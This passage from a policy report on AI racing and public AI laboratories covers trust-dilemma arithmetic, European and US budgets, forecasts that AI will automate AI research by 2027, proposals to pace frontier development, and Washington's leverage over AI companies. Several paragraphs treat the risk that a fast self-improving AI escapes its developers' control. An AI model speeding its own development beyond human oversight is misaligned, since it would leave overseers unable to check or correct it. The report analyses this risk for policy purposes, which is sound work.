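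Making a race safer can also make racing more tempting. Suppose that safety research adds half a point to every racer's score in the trust dilemma. Both states then get 1.5 if they both race, and a lone racer gets 2.5. The average score from racing rises to 1.5 + q, so a state will keep its limits only if 3q > 1.5 + q. It now has to be more than 75% sure that its rival will keep its limits too, up from 50%. The research is probably still worth funding, because states may race anyway, but a government should not present it as a substitute for limits on the race.

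A government could do more by limiting the companies too. Katzke and Futerman distinguish keeping a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence. Companies could compete over medical tools, robots and office software while the government restricted fully automated AI research. That would be an alternative to an open-ended race, but some companies would have to give up plans they consider essential.

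### Countries that cannot win

The argument is much weaker for a country with almost no chance of winning. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. EFAI's planned allowance is about 11,400 chips. Even tripling its budget would hardly change the result of a race between the superpowers.

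Suppose, again with invented numbers, that victory is worth 100, racing costs 5 and a middle power has a 2% chance of winning:

0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3

A bounded project that costs 1 and produces benefits worth 3 gives the middle power a net gain of 2. It would need a 7% chance of winning for racing to be equally attractive. A superpower with a 50% chance would value the same race at 45. The danger that someone else will dominate hardly affects the middle power's choice, because it faces nearly the same danger whether it races or not.

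A middle power may also benefit from letting others go first. Abraham and colleagues mention that later developers can learn from the leader's work, which could make second place more valuable than first. A middle power could spend its money on using AI well in factories and hospitals, and on defences that work against any attacker.

A bounded project would not protect a state from a superpower that really had a decisive advantage. The state would have to rely on allies, a treaty or its control over something the leaders need, such as equipment for making chips. Joining a frontier partnership like Belfield's might offer more influence than running a small independent laboratory, but it would also mean joining the race. Not every country that falls behind will accept its position peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer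 a preventive war.

The argument for decisive advantage is harder to answer for Europe as a whole than for any one of its members. Finland cannot plausibly win a race to superintelligence alone, but the EU could afford CFG's €30 billion laboratory and perhaps something larger. As European governments pool more of their resources, they can less easily justify a bounded project by saying they could not have won the race.

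### When the argument succeeds

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would choose to race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. If a treaty or deterrence could bring China's chance below 10%, the government would do better to hold back.

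The choice therefore depends on how far one state's restraint affects the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that rivals are substantially less likely to race against a state that holds back. If they are wrong, a superpower's limits on its best AI are much harder to defend. The argument defeats such limits if all of these conditions hold:

- AI progress accelerates so much that a lead becomes decisive before rivals can copy, steal or sabotage the leading system.
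- The leading state keeps control of that system.
- The rival would race whatever the state did, or could hide its project from inspectors.
- The state has a realistic chance of finishing first.

The conditions about speed and control are hard to meet together. The faster AI improves itself, the less time its developers have to check whether it still does what they want. Evidence that a small lead could be decisive should therefore make a government less confident that it could use such a lead safely.

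A superpower that believed all four conditions held would be reckless to limit its best AI unilaterally and without any check on its rival. It could instead offer to limit its AI only while inspectors confirmed that the rival was keeping to the same limit. That offer could be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would also need penalties heavy enough to deter cheating.

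## Money, timing and political support in 2025 and 2026

Governments have budgeted less for most bounded AI projects than four American companies spend in a day. Europe's largest plans will start late if the fastest forecasts of AI progress are right, though this matters much more for some missions than for others. Political support is harder to judge, because slowing AI companies down and building a public laboratory are separate aims, and many people who want one are not asking for the other.

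### Public budgets and company spending

Capital spending forecasts for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta add up to $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The total comes to about $2 billion a day, and the last column of the table shows how long the four companies would take at that rate to spend as much as each public project's budget. Euros are converted at $1.14, the rate used in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

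| Project | Date of figure | Amount | Status | Equivalent company spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | October 2026 | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Forecast; over $515 billion spent by the end of September | 1 year |
| CFG's laboratory | September 2024 | €35 billion over three years | Proposal | 20 days |
| EU gigafactories | July 2026 | €30 billion | About €1 billion of EU money is firm | 17 days |
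| EFAI | December 2026 | More than €1 billion | Promised | 14 hours |
| Genesis Mission, platform and challenges | 2026 | Just over $600 million | Offered in grants and awards | 7 hours |
| LawZero | September 2026 | Up to C$300 million | Promised by Canada and Germany | Under 3 hours |
| Next Frontier AI (Germany) | May 2026 | €125 million | Programme launched | Under 2 hours |
| RAISE | November 2025 | €107 million | Pilot budget | 1.5 hours |

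The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. The four companies compete with one another, and many of their new data centres will serve paying customers instead of training frontier models. But Meta, the smallest spender of the four, plans to invest at least $135 billion this year, about four times the whole gigafactory plan.

The gap has also widened since CFG asked for €35 billion. Microsoft was then spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres, and on Fitzgerald's figures its capital spending will average more than $42 billion a quarter in 2026. To keep the same position relative to Microsoft, a laboratory would now have to ask for more than twice as much. Supply is also a constraint. Microsoft recently cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and public buyers may face the same delays.

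CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier AI. EFAI's opening budget is about that size, but it has to cover all of the laboratory's work for years. Germany's Next Frontier AI programme has an eighth of that sum. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) describes the programme as an attempt to create cutting-edge laboratories.

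Projects that do not have to match the frontier look much more affordable. The four companies spend the five-year budget of the Great Refactor, IFP's plan to rewrite vulnerable code, in about 72 minutes. They would spend the cost of the final training run for CERN's particle physics model, at the highest estimate given earlier, in 12 minutes, so cost would be a weak reason for a government to reject either project.

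### How much of the €30 billion is committed

The EU's gigafactories are its largest attempt to close the computing gap. In February 2025, Commission President von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of these centres. The plan has since grown to seven centres and €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 advanced AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, for a total of at least 600,000. That is about 50 times as many chips as EFAI's computing allowance represents. Companies, researchers and public authorities across Europe would share them.

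Of the €30 billion, the Commission expects €20 billion from private investors and up to €10 billion from the EU and its member states. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future, and member states are expected to match it. If they do, the public commitment will be about €2 billion:

2 ÷ 30 ≈ 7% of the plan, or 2 ÷ 10 = 20% of the public share

Most of the remaining public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which the member states have not yet agreed.

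Even the committed funding will not pay for construction directly. The EU and the states will promise to buy computing time, and a consortium can use that promise to assure investors of at least one large customer. This protects taxpayers if a centre never opens. It also means private companies will own and run the machines, so a public laboratory will be one customer among many.

The private share is uncertain too. In 2025, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of investors and companies, pledged €150 billion for European AI. When Communications of the ACM asked about the money, a spokeswoman said only that investors "stand ready to activate" it. The gigafactory consortia will have to make firmer offers in their bids.

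European centres will also get less for each euro than American ones if they pay local prices for power. McNeil reports the Commission's finding that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still come from America. The centres would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but not on American chip designers.

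### Two calendars

The gigafactory programme is already behind schedule. An announcement of advice for bidders, published by Commersant, said the formal call would come in early 2026. EuroHPC, which runs the programme, opened the call on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now extends the deadline for one of the two groups of contracts to 4 February 2027, because member states need more time to approve their budgets. The deadline for the other group passed on 3 December.

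EFAI may also have been delayed. In January, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that France, Germany and the Commission would launch a "European Frontier AI initiative" in late March. This was probably EFAI under an earlier name. If so, it started eight months late.

Two warnings make these delays look more serious. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to act.

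| Expected date | Event |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers, in the AI Futures Project's forecast |
| April to June 2027 | EFAI's laboratory starts work |
| Before 2028 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks; the AI Futures Project's authors give this a 35–65% chance |
| November 2027 to May 2028 | Snabe's 12 to 18 months run out |
| January 2028 | The EU's next long-term budget begins |
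| Mid-2028 | The first gigafactories open |
| 2034 | End of the period over which RAISE is to develop |

If the AI Futures Project is right, EFAI will have only a few months to hire people and run its first experiments before AI can do the same research, and the gigafactories will open too late to affect the outcome. But the forecast is far from certain. Before this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and a forecast that changed this much in one revision could change back. Governments should plan for the short timeline, but projects that finish after 2027 could still be useful.

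According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), Snabe thinks Europe is far behind in developing AI and has 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) presents this as a deadline for the whole AI race, but Snabe is not arguing that Europe should compete in every field. The blueprint's figures may explain why. It counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain, according to 观察者网's *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

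Industrial AI is a narrower goal than frontier AI, and factories could start using existing models within months. Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial technology, so the company would benefit from the priority he recommends. The blueprint isn't binding. One of its main targets is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If the world total quadrupled in that time, Europe would need at least 12 times as much as it has now. But the seven gigafactories would somewhat more than double the capacity of the EU's present network of AI centres.

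### What keeps its value if frontier AI arrives first

Late projects lose the most if a better AI system could replace what they produce. EFAI faces this risk because it will look for new AI architectures. If companies can automate AI research, they could assign thousands of agents to the same search and test the results on far more chips. EFAI would still train researchers who do not work for those companies, and Europe would need such people to judge foreign systems. But EFAI's founders could no longer expect it to make the main breakthroughs. CFG's laboratory would have the same problem and would cost 30 times as much.

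Scientific programmes are in a better position when they own something AI needs. The Genesis Mission's laboratories have robotic equipment, places to test new materials and decades of experimental data. A much better AI system would make all of these more useful. CERN would still need a small, fast model to process its collisions. A frontier system might help to write one in an afternoon, but CERN would then have lost only the modest sum it spent on the first version.

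Better AI would make the Great Refactor, a defensive project, cheaper, but it would also help attackers find flaws in code the project had not yet rewritten. The project is therefore most valuable if it rewrites the most important libraries before attackers have those tools. Air filters and disease surveillance take years to install, and software cannot replace a missing filter. Governments that believe forecasts of rapid AI progress should therefore start these physical projects first.

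LawZero's system could lose much of its value by arriving late. By then, companies would have built their products around agents and their own safeguards, and might not want to add another check. A late but reliable check could still be useful if those safeguards failed, so the funding would not be wasted.

A separate expert group reached a similar conclusion in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The paper treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial, and focuses on access to foreign systems because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Such access would let most bounded projects use the best tools without building them, but a foreign government could still cut it off, as the United States showed in June 2026.

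### Calls to slow the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Of the political proposals made in 2026, this comes closest to asking for a bounded public project, because governments could fund a programme to build the tools and outsiders could test the results. One such tool could be a way to verify what a data centre is training.

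Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers that would include:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing;
- evaluators inside the laboratories;
- government power to block risky training; and
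- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. The waiting period directly addresses the danger that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can respond. But if only American companies waited, they could lose their entire lead over China in two or three months.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor can. But a waiting period for much stronger models would mainly delay the companies that build them, including Anthropic, so his criticism fits some details of the plan better than the whole.

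On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

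Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results. This is a serious objection for anyone who agrees with Bengio that AI systems with goals are dangerous, because a strict limit on perplexity would restrict an honest predictor like the one LawZero wants to build, while a company could go on training agents to pursue goals more effectively. The proposal would need a second measure for the ability to act.

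*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress: Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to have automated AI research.

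In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account said AI should always remain under human control. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight. The two countries' willingness to talk is useful because any limit on their best AI would need both of them, but neither has yet accepted a limit that inspectors could check.

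### Slowing companies and funding a laboratory

None of these proposals would set up a public AI laboratory. A senator can consistently support either the MONITOR Act or the Genesis Mission's grants while opposing the other, because the Act concerns what companies may release and the grants concern what the government should fund.

Governments that have funded public projects have mostly given reasons other than slowing AI. Canada's minister wanted sovereign capacity from LawZero, and EFAI's founders want European technology and start-ups. The Commission presents the gigafactories as a way to end dependence on foreign suppliers, which European leaders fear could be "weaponized" against them, McNeil reports. These reasons for spending money would survive a change in expert opinion about the dangers of AI, but they are much weaker as reasons to keep a limit on what a laboratory may build.

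Slowing AI companies and funding public laboratories can still support each other. If companies had to wait before using each new model to build the next, a slow public laboratory would have more time to produce something useful. A regulator would also need independent scientists to test companies' claims, and a public laboratory could train them. But a slowdown could equally persuade politicians that public laboratories were a way to overtake the companies. A law that slows companies should therefore also apply to state projects.

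### The appeal of winning

Politicians who want their country to lead in AI have a simpler message. In its 2025 plan, the White House promised global dominance, and by September 2026 Trump was telling Americans that whoever wins AI wins. His adviser dismissed Amodei's proposal, which suggests that the administration will resist rules that seem likely to slow American companies, even when those companies ask for them. But Trump has also signed safety commitments with the same industry and talked to China about guardrails, so he may still accept limits that he can present as protecting the lead.

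European leaders now use similar language. At the summit where EFAI began, Macron said that Europe can win the race. The French presidency predicted that joint projects by eight large companies could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, Hürriyet Daily News reports. That is about 150 times EFAI's opening budget, and no one can calculate a comparable figure for a disaster that did not happen. A minister defending safety research therefore has to explain a risk instead of promising growth and jobs, as they could for an industrial project.

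Talk of catching up also gives officials a reason to move fast. Jano Costard of SPRIND, the German agency that runs Next Frontier AI, told Euronews that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market. This urgency can help a bounded project get funding, but politicians who funded it to compete with the leading laboratories may ask at the first review why it is not competitive.

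### How Washington steers private developers

The US government has not built its own frontier AI laboratory in the two years since the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, but it has found other ways to influence AI companies. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally determine what technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July.

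The June 2026 executive order gave the government another tool, 30 days of early access. Although the order authorises no compulsory licensing, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies face a licensing system in practice. After Anthropic lost two products for nearly three weeks, other companies have good reason to agree to voluntary requests.

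Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These commitments follow from an accord the companies signed with Trump in September.

Steering private companies is cheaper for the government than running a national laboratory, since investors pay for the chips. It probably weakens the case for a Manhattan Project for AI, because the government already sees the best models early. It also lets an alarmed government stop a dangerous release within days, which no public laboratory could do.

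However, the method has no fixed limits, and officials can tighten or relax their demands without a vote. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell which abilities would lead the government to block a model. The government also does not accept the same restraint on its own uses of AI. When Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026. Congress should therefore write into law any limits on military use at an American public laboratory.

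For European governments, the events of June are an argument for both sovereignty and bounded missions. A hospital or research network that relies on one American model could lose access to it because of a decision in Washington. Europe would not necessarily need the world's best model to guard against this, because a somewhat weaker one on European computers could keep essential services running and would be much cheaper to maintain.

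### What the public prefers

Americans are more cautious about AI than their government's slogans suggest. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in technology. In the survey, 80% preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. More respondents wanted the country to develop AI with a broad group of allies than alone.

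The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. About 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

The choices offered in these surveys did not mention China, and people who accept slower progress in general might answer differently if told that a rival would take the lead. Both surveys also predate the 2026 incidents and calls for a slowdown. Politicians who want to regulate companies can take some encouragement from the results, but respondents were not asked whether they would pay for a public laboratory or keep its limits in place if China pulled ahead.
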